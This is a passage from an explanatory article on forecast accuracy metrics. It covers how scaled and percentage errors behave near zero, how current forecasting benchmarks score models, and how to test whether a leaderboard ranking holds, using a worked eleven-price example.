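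The shared denominator is more likely to be near zero when the history is short. If a series has k independent past changes, each with a positive density at zero, the probability that their average size is below a small value ε is proportional to εᵏ. The probability of a scaled error above t therefore falls in proportion to 1/tᵏ as t grows. With one past change, the expected scaled error is infinite, for the same reason that the expected APE is. With two, the expected scaled error is finite but its variance is infinite. A few more observations solve the problem for prices that change continually.

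Scaled errors can still have a zero denominator when prices often stay the same. If a price has a 90% chance of being unchanged on any day, independently of other days, about 4% of items will show no change in 30 days. The scale for those items is zero, so any nonzero error becomes infinite and the scaled error of a perfect forecast is undefined.

Davydenko and Fildes found outliers of this kind in the short series of their supply-chain data, although both the MASE and their own measure showed that the managers' adjustments helped overall. They advise against trimming scaled errors because it biases the average, as it does for percentage errors. They consider it safe to trim 5% from each end of the logarithms of the ratios, because these are more symmetric. A geometric mean is also less sensitive to outliers. In the example with 99 ordinary series, the scaled error of 1,000 would raise it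 only from 1 to 1.07. However, it still fails if either method's error on a series is exactly zero.

### The MASE and tests of equal accuracy

Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, defends the MASE because it works with the Diebold–Mariano test, a standard check of whether two forecasters' accuracy differs by more than chance would explain. The test divides the average difference between their losses by its standard error and compares the result with a standard normal distribution. This comparison is reliable only if the differences have a finite mean and variance. Scaled errors meet that condition whenever absolute errors do, because every error in a series is divided by the same number. Percentage errors may fail it because each error is divided by its own actual, which can be close to zero.

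Franses simulated a quantity that varies around zero and depends equally on two predictors. Two models each used one of the predictors and made 1,000 forecasts. Over 10,000 repetitions, the test statistic followed the expected bell curve for squared, absolute and absolute scaled errors. It did not for absolute percentage errors, symmetric percentage errors or errors relative to the naive forecast's error at the same moment.

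The result for symmetric percentage errors depends on the denominator. Franses divides by |F + A|, which can produce enormous errors when the forecast F and the actual A have opposite signs, whereas dividing by |F| + |A| keeps the variance finite.

Within one series, the MASE passes the test because it only rescales the mean absolute error. Davydenko and Fildes's two objections concern averaging across series with different scales, some of them close to zero, so his argument does not resolve either one.

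### Why slow-selling items look badly forecast

Scores with a shared denominator can also mislead analysts who compare groups of items. Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts*, using shop sales as an example. If many customers each have a small, independent chance of buying one unit, daily sales approximately follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Sales of an item that averages 100 a day therefore typically vary by about 10, or 10%, while sales of an item that averages one a day vary by about one, or 100%.

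No forecaster can remove this variation, even one who knows the true average. The table shows the best scores such a forecaster can expect over many days by always predicting the median. The MASE column assumes a long sales history.

| Average daily sales | Lowest expected WAPE | Lowest expected MASE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.74 |
| 1 | 74% | 0.70 |
| 10 | 25% | 0.71 |
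| 100 | 8% | 0.71 |

Tichy and colleagues call a WAPE of about 70% excellent for an item that sells once a day, but 20% disappointing for one that sells 100 times a day. A manager who sets the same percentage target for both would blame the slow-selling item's forecaster for unavoidable noise.

To show how large the effect is in practice, they took the M5 sales data and constructed predictions for which actual sales varied as a Poisson distribution would imply. By design, these predictions were equally good in every department. Yet the WAPE was 37% in a food department that averaged 2.45 sales per item and day, and 77% in a hobby department that averaged 0.32. The mean absolute error was instead higher for food, at 0.90, than for hobbies, at 0.24.

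One recommended approach is to group observations by predicted sales and compare each group's score with the best achievable one. Grouping by actual sales would recreate the forecaster's dilemma. The method matters less when choosing between two forecasters of the same items, since the same noise affects both.

The researchers work for Blue Yonder, which sells forecasting software to retailers and benefits from a standard that allows large percentage errors. Their calculation is still sound where its assumptions hold. Sainsbury's, the British supermarket chain whose data they also use, sells 87.5% of its items singly. But a hardware shop may sell no bathroom tiles for weeks and then sell enough for a whole bathroom. The Poisson limit is far too strict for such products.

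In the table, the MASE avoids most of the problem because the same noise affects the naive forecast's errors. For the four listed averages from 0.5 to 100, the best expected score is between 0.70 and 0.74, and for averages between those listed it is at most about 0.83. However, an item that averages 0.1 sales a day has a 5% chance of selling nothing in 30 days, which makes its scale zero.

### What current benchmarks use

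Developers of general forecasting models, which predict series they were not trained on, now mostly report the MASE. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) originally scored point forecasts by their MAPE divided by that of the seasonal naive forecast. It scored probability forecasts by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the absolute error to them. On nature data, an automatic version of the Theta method had a MAPE more than five times that of the seasonal naive forecast, but a CRPS only 3% higher. Low actuals could explain the gap, although the CRPS also depends on the predicted uncertainty.

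More recent papers report the MASE for GIFT-Eval. According to *$t_0$* (2026), which introduces a forecasting model, the benchmark scales each series by the seasonal naive error on past data, divides the result by the seasonal naive forecast's own score, and takes a geometric mean over 97 combinations of data set, frequency and horizon. The second division corrects for periods and horizons that are harder to forecast than the past data suggest. *It's TIME* (2026), a newer benchmark with 50 data sets, also divides by the seasonal naive score and takes a geometric mean. *Timestral* (2026), another paper on a forecasting model, reports MASE-based results for both benchmarks and a third, fev-bench.

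This procedure only partly answers Davydenko and Fildes's first objection. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026), a variant that gives models additional context, describes averaging the MASEs arithmetically within each of 78 groups, dividing each average by the seasonal naive forecast's average for that group, and then taking a geometric mean across groups. One series that barely moved can therefore still dominate its group's average.

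Benchmarks handle such series differently. In *fev-bench*, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) warn that the MASE becomes unstable when the seasonal error approaches zero, and report checking that this does not happen in their 100 tasks. They also limit each task's ratio to between 0.01 and 100 before taking the geometric mean, and publish WAPEs in a supplement.

Checking the data in advance is harder for computer system measurements because many stay constant for long periods. *This Time is Different* (2025), from the monitoring company Datadog, introduces BOOM, a benchmark with 2,807 sets of such measurements. If the seasonal naive forecast has exactly zero error for any series in a set, on past data or in a scored period, the researchers move the whole set to a separate group, which they score by plain mean absolute error.

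Scoring flat series separately keeps them in the evaluation without letting them distort the main score. Most models had mean absolute errors of 0.003 or less on the flat group, while TimesFM 2.0 had 0.014. However, a series with a tiny but nonzero naive error stays in the main group, where it can still distort the score.

For the main group, BOOM adds 0.00001 to each score before taking logarithms, so that a perfect forecast does not reduce the geometric mean to zero. With a constant this small, one perfect forecast would still strongly affect a small comparison. Among 100 tasks, changing one ratio from 1 to 0 would lower the geometric mean by about 11%, compared with 4.5% under fev-bench's lower limit of 0.01. BOOM has thousands of test cases, so a few zeros affect its mean much less.

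### Scaled errors for questions with numerical answers

Researchers also use these scores outside forecasting. Abbood, Meng and Collier (2025), in *Time to Revisit Exact Match*, tested six open language models on 3,434 questions whose answers were dates or durations. Benchmarks usually count only exact matches, so an answer one year off scores the same as one a century off. The researchers therefore also scored the answers by sMAPE and a version of the MASE.

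The sMAPE ranked the models and prompts similarly to exact matching, with absolute rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.92 on the two sets of questions. The MASE ranking correlated only weakly with exact matching, at about 0.4. Llama-3.1-8B ranked last by exact match but second by MASE. Abbood and colleagues suggest that the MASE reflects knowledge of plausible ranges, such as how long people live, and that training on synthetic data had damaged this knowledge in the other model families.

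The close agreement of the sMAPE is unsurprising because an exact answer always has an error of zero and the version used caps the error of every wrong answer at 100%. The weak agreement of the MASE is harder to interpret because the two scores cover different answers. An unreadable answer counts as a 100% error under the sMAPE but cannot be included in the MASE, and dates have a MASE but no sMAPE. A model could therefore rank higher under the MASE partly because its unreadable answers are left out.

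These questions have no past values, so the researchers scale errors by how far the correct answers lie from their average. They describe the denominator as the mean deviation of all the answers of a given type, but their formula divides each error by the distance between that question's correct answer and the average. A correct answer close to the average would therefore produce a near-zero denominator.

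One of the paper's examples gives a nine-year error a score of 5.12, which implies a denominator of about 1.8 years. That seems small for the average spread of calendar years but would be plausible for the distance of a single year from the average. Answers that were too high on one set of questions had a mean MASE of 48 and a standard deviation of 335, so a few extreme values probably dominated the average. Recalculating the MASE with one fixed denominator per type of answer would show how much of the new ranking is due to these values.

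## Running the comparison and testing whether the ranking holds

On the eleven prices, P ranks first under some scores and the naive forecast under others, and the order of P and Q also changes with the score. An analyst who computes every score before choosing one can therefore choose which forecast wins. The best protection is to settle the target, the score and the set of items before seeing any errors, and then to check whether the ranking holds under reasonable changes to those choices.

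### Before seeing the errors

The procedure starts with the decision that the forecasts will inform. Suppose a shop will buy one of each of the eleven items and must set a separate budget for each one now. Each unit of money left over in a budget costs the shop as much as a unit of shortfall. Its loss on each item is proportional to the absolute error, so it should ask for medians and score them by mean absolute error. If a shortfall cost three times as much as money left over, the shop should instead ask for the 75th percentile and count each unit of shortfall three times in the score.

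The analyst then tells every forecaster the target and the score. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers in which researchers trained only their own method to minimise absolute errors, while the competing methods minimised squared errors. The researchers then compared all the methods by mean absolute error, so some of the new method's lead may have come from being trained on the same kind of error used to score it.

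All forecasters need scores on the same items, which requires a rule for missing forecasts. When a model fails on a task, Shchur and colleagues give it the seasonal naive forecast's error. This keeps the tasks the same for everyone, but with prices it could reward a forecaster for skipping difficult items, because the naive forecast is often hard to beat. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that collects forecasts before the outcomes exist, describes a ranking that compares two models only on tasks both completed. It requires at least 30 shared tasks, from five data sets and spanning seven days. Whichever rule the analyst chooses, the results should include the number of missing forecasts.

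The analyst next checks the denominators and, if the plan is to report a percentage or a ratio, sets a floor (1 in the example) based on earlier prices. The mean absolute error needs no floor.

The comparison should also include a naive forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues note that if a price follows a random walk, a method can beat the naive forecast only by luck.

Finally, the analyst chooses a second score of a different kind. The mean absolute log ratio is useful because it measures errors as proportions and has the same target, the median. The WAPE and the relative MAE would add nothing here, since they rank forecasters in the same order as the mean absolute error. The analyst scores the cheap items separately, in money.

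### The eleven prices, scored

The first three rows of the table are the scores chosen for the shop. The others show what would have happened under different choices.

| Score | Items | P | Naive forecast | Q | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (main score) | All | 5.48 | 4.12 | 6.39 | Naive, P, Q |
| Mean absolute log ratio (second score) | Floor of 1 | 0.152 | 0.130 | 0.163 | Naive, P, Q |
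| Mean absolute error | Three cheapest | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | Tie |
| sMAPE | All | 54.8% | 52.3% | 55.6% | Naive, P, Q |
| Root mean squared error | All | 9.81 | 5.30 | 8.99 | Naive, Q, P |
| MdAPE | All | 30% | 12.5% | 20% | Naive, Q, P |
| MdAPE | Floor of 1 | 9% | 11.25% | 17% | P, naive, Q |
| MAPE | All | 348.9% | 382.3% | 349.3% | P, Q, naive |
| MAPE | Floor of 1 | 17.3% | 13.1% | 17.8% | Naive, P, Q |

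For this shop, the naive forecast ranks first and P second. Counting the rows in which each forecast does best is a poor way to rank them, because all the rows summarise the same errors and some metrics, such as the MAPE over all items, are poor choices for these data.

Near-zero prices do not distort the root mean squared error, but it ranks Q ahead of P because P's forecast for item 11 was off by 30. Without that item, P would have the lowest root mean squared error of the three, at 3.99, against 4.57 for the naive forecast and 7.96 for Q. A handful of series dominated the M-competition's ranking by this score in the same way.

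That sensitivity is useful to a buyer for whom one miss of 30 is much worse than ten misses of 3. Every score makes some errors count more than others, so the table should include every choice the analyst could have defended beforehand. Readers with other needs can then find the row that suits them.

### Could chance explain the order?

A paired bootstrap estimates how much the ranking depends on which items are in the sample. The analyst draws eleven items at random from the eleven, allowing repeats, and takes every forecaster's error on each item drawn. The analyst recalculates the difference between two forecasters' scores and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

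Drawing the same items for every forecaster matters because some items are hard for everyone. With this pairing, the difference between P's and Q's mean absolute errors has a standard error of about 1.9, compared with about 3.1 if the analyst drew items separately for each forecaster. The figures below are approximate.

| Comparison | Difference in mean absolute error | 95% interval | Resamples in which the first has the lower error |
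|---|---|---|---|
| P minus Q | −0.91 | −4.5 to 3.0 | 68% |
| P minus naive | 1.36 | −1.6 to 5.6 | 27% |
| Q minus naive | 2.27 | 0.5 to 4.4 | Under 1% |

P's lead over Q could easily be luck. P's deficit against the naive forecast depends almost entirely on item 11, which is missing from 35% of the resamples. The MdAPE without a floor is even less dependable, because in about 5% of resamples at least six of the eleven draws are near-zero items, which pushes P's and Q's MdAPEs to 400% or more.

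Only the last interval excludes zero, and with so few items that is weak evidence. Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, found that an ordinary bootstrap with 28 data sets declares a false difference 6% to 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. One of their checks for small samples reverses the signs of the differences between two forecasts' errors. If Q and the naive forecast were interchangeable, each difference would be equally likely to have the opposite sign. Nine of the eleven differences are nonzero, so there are 512 possible sign patterns. In 28 of these, or 5.5%, the total difference is at least as large as the observed one. That narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold, even before allowing for the analyst's three comparisons.

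Eleven prices are therefore too few to rank P and Q. Sikder and Pillutla define the resolution of a comparison as the smallest true difference that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time. For P and Q it is about 6.2, almost seven times the difference of 0.91 between them. If further items resembled these, the analyst would need roughly 420 items to detect a difference of that size.

When each item has several forecasts, the analyst should resample whole items, because the errors on one item tend to rise and fall together. Twelve monthly forecasts for each of eleven items, for example, give 132 errors but only eleven items to resample. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares language models trained with different rewards for accurate probabilities, using five forecasts for each question. Its bootstrap resamples whole questions, keeping all five forecasts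 for each. For one reward, the 95% interval for the improvement over the untrained model excludes zero, but the 99% interval does not.

Shchur and colleagues similarly resample whole tasks 1,000 times, keeping all models' results on each task together. They give intervals only for differences between pairs of models, because an interval around each model's own score ignores the correlation between models.

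### How far a change of score moves the ranking

In *LiveHouse-TS*, Wen and colleagues compared eight general forecasting models and four classical methods. On data recorded every six minutes, Sundial ranked second and Toto-1.0 seventh by root mean squared error, but the two swapped places when ranked by MAPE.

The only six-minute series is the water level in San Francisco. The paper says it reports MAPE only for series that stay away from zero, but in a sample of 240 readings this one ranged from −0.042 to 1.84, with an average of 1.01. Near-zero readings clearly inflated the percentages. Sundial's root mean squared error was 0.294, so its mean absolute error, which can't be larger, was at most 29% of that average. Yet its MAPE was 60%. The moving average had a MAPE of 186%.

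Near-zero readings probably explain much of Sundial's fall, but Toto's rise may have another cause. The benchmark calculates root mean squared error from each model's mean forecast and MAPE from its median forecast, so a model with a poor mean and a good median will rank higher by MAPE on any data. Toto shows the same pattern on Bitcoin, whose price is far from zero. Toto and the model Chronos-Bolt both had a MAPE of 1.1% there, but Toto's root mean squared error was 1,162, against Chronos-Bolt's 803. Scoring the median forecasts of the water level by mean absolute error would help separate the two explanations.

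A single series is also an extreme case. Over all ten data sets, the same four models were the top four by both scores, although Toto still moved from last to fifth. This fits the large study *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, which found only small discrepancies between scores. It compared methods by average rank, which evens out the peculiarities of individual series. Cerqueira, Roque and Soares (2025), in *ModelRadar*, likewise cite earlier work showing that most scores agree on the best method when the sample is large enough.

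A method that ranks first overall can still do worse than others on some parts of the data. In *ModelRadar*'s comparison of 24 methods, the neural network NHITS was the best overall, but simpler classical methods did better when the data contained anomalies. A shop that sells mostly cheap items should look at the results for those items, even if the same method ranks first overall on every score.

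### One total or many customers

The choice of what to score can matter more than the choice of error formula. In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) studied a marketplace where businesses hire technicians. They forecast the monthly value of the work for the whole market and for 1,887 individual customers. The company's own method adjusts the value from the same month a year earlier for recent growth.

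That method ranked 2nd of 19 on the market total and 23rd of 25 on individual customers. The two comparisons used different methods, dates and scores, so Islam and Mohammed repeated them with the same 19 methods and the same dates. The company's method then ranked 2nd on the market total and 17th on individual customers. Changing the score on the market total from WAPE to RMSSE only moved it from 2nd to 1st.

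The reversal happens because customers' ups and downs largely cancel out in the total. In a typical month the total moves by 7% of its average level, while the median customer moves by 32%. Almost any method can forecast the smooth total, so the difference between good and bad methods shows up in the forecasts for individual customers.

To see where the change occurs, the researchers divided all 5,779 customers into groups of similar-sized buyers and forecast each group's total. The table shows where the company's method ranked among the 19.

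| Number of groups | Rank by median WAPE | Rank by mean RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 14 | 14 |
| 25 | 14 | 14 |
| 125 | 16 | 17 |
| 625 | 16 | 17 |

Most of the fall occurs as soon as the total is split into five. The choice of score matters less, though it still moves the method by three places in the first row. That row also conflicts with the earlier check, in which RMSSE improved the method's rank, so the method's exact rank on the market total is uncertain.

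Its low rank on individual customers is much more stable. When Islam and Mohammed resampled whole customers 2,000 times, the method ranked 23rd in 1,992 of the resamples. In the Walmart data from the M5 competition, a simple method of the same kind also ranked first of seven on total sales but last on individual products.

The shop in the example sets a separate budget for each item, so it should score each item's forecast. If it needed only one budget for the whole order, it should score the forecast total, where misses in opposite directions cancel. The actual total is 375.17. P's forecasts add up to 435.5 and the naive forecast's to 361.5, so the naive forecast beats P by much more on the total than it does item by item.

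### When the denominators do not match

Islam and Mohammed also describe a mistake they made while testing a rule that averages the forecasts of the three methods with the best record for each customer. In their first analysis, the rule appeared to do much worse than always using the company's existing method. They had divided the individual methods' errors by the naive forecast's root mean squared error, as RMSSE requires, but the rule's errors by the naive forecast's mean absolute error. The second denominator is smaller, so it made the rule's score too high. With the correct denominator, the rule's error was 23.5% lower than the existing method's.

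*LiveHouse-TS* may contain a similar mistake. Wen and colleagues report that Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 rank near the top of three older benchmarks by CRPS (the score for probability forecasts) but at the bottom of the general models in their own. They attribute the drop to changing conditions in live data.

Their results for Bitcoin suggest a different explanation. Five of the twelve methods have a CRPS about equal to their MAPE, as expected if both were shares of the price. The other seven, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5, have ordinary MAPEs of 1.0% to 1.5% but a CRPS about 7 to 14 times as large. The same seven also differ from the rest on river flow. Extremely wide predicted ranges could also produce such scores, but seven such different methods are unlikely to share that fault. Chronos-2 comes first in the paper's other CRPS ranking, which normalises every model's errors in the same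 way.

An analyst can catch this kind of error by running the naive forecast through the scoring code twice, once as the benchmark and once as an ordinary competitor. If its relative score is not exactly 1, the denominators differ.

### Checking the score against the decision

A correctly calculated error score can still be a poor guide to the decision a forecast supports. Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025), in *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets*, tested this with 192 forecasts of hourly German electricity prices. Using prices from 2020 to 2024, they simulated two batteries, one that takes an hour to charge fully and one that takes three. Each battery charges when the forecast price is lowest and discharges when it is highest.

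The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with profit across the forecasts, ignoring the sign. A value of 1 would mean the measure ranked the forecasts exactly as profit did.

| Measure | One-hour battery | Three-hour battery |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Correlation between forecast and actual prices within each day | 0.80 | 0.89 |
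| Gap between the day's extreme prices and the prices at the predicted hours | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The battery's owner needs to know which hours will be cheap and which expensive, not the exact prices. A forecast that is €10 too high in every hour still identifies the right hours. Maciejowska and colleagues illustrate this with two forecasts that both have a root mean squared error of 10 and a mean absolute error of 9, though one earns €24.68 and the other €0.16.

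The last measure in the table correlates highly with profit because it is almost a calculation of the profit itself. An analyst who can simulate the decision might as well report the profit directly. The correlations for the usual scores are low partly because the forecasts being compared were broadly competent. In 2024 the average profit with the one-hour battery was €94.37 per megawatt hour, with a standard deviation across forecasts of only €3.81. The usual scores might still separate a useful forecast from a useless one, but they were a poor guide for choosing among good ones. Choosing the best forecast instead of the worst was worth €19.19 per megawatt hour in 2024.

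### Questions to ask of someone else's leaderboard

Whether a ranking holds depends partly on how many independent observations are behind it. GIFT-Eval has 97 tasks, but Sikder and Pillutla point out that they come from only 28 data sets. They calculate that the smallest difference in average rank the benchmark can detect is 6.8 places, whereas adjacent models in its top ten are typically 0.91 places apart. Detecting differences that small would take about 48 times as many data sets. BOOM has 2,554 series, enough to separate all the adjacent models in its top ten if each series counts as independent. If the series are grouped into 23 domains, only five of the nine adjacent pairs can be separated.

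Adding a model to a leaderboard can reverse the order of two existing models if the leaderboard averages each model's rank on every task. When the new model's error on a task falls between those of two existing models, the gap between their ranks on that task grows by one place. Across four leaderboards, Sikder and Pillutla found 43 pairs in the top ten that swapped places although neither model's results had changed. Ranking models by the geometric mean of their errors relative to a fixed benchmark avoids these reversals.

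A ranking can change if the models did not run under comparable conditions. When Sikder and Pillutla shortened the history that four models received to 512 past values, the errors of two of them rose by 15.3%, more than the 11.8% gap between first and tenth place on GIFT-Eval. The ranking can also be affected if models saw the test data during training. Shchur and colleagues consider automatic detection of such overlap an unsolved problem, so for public data they rely on developers to report it.

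Readers should also look for the naive forecast's score, the treatment of zeros and missing forecasts, and the number of observations that any floor or trimming removed. If the leaderboard publishes the individual forecasts and actuals, they can recalculate the ranking with the score that suits their decision.
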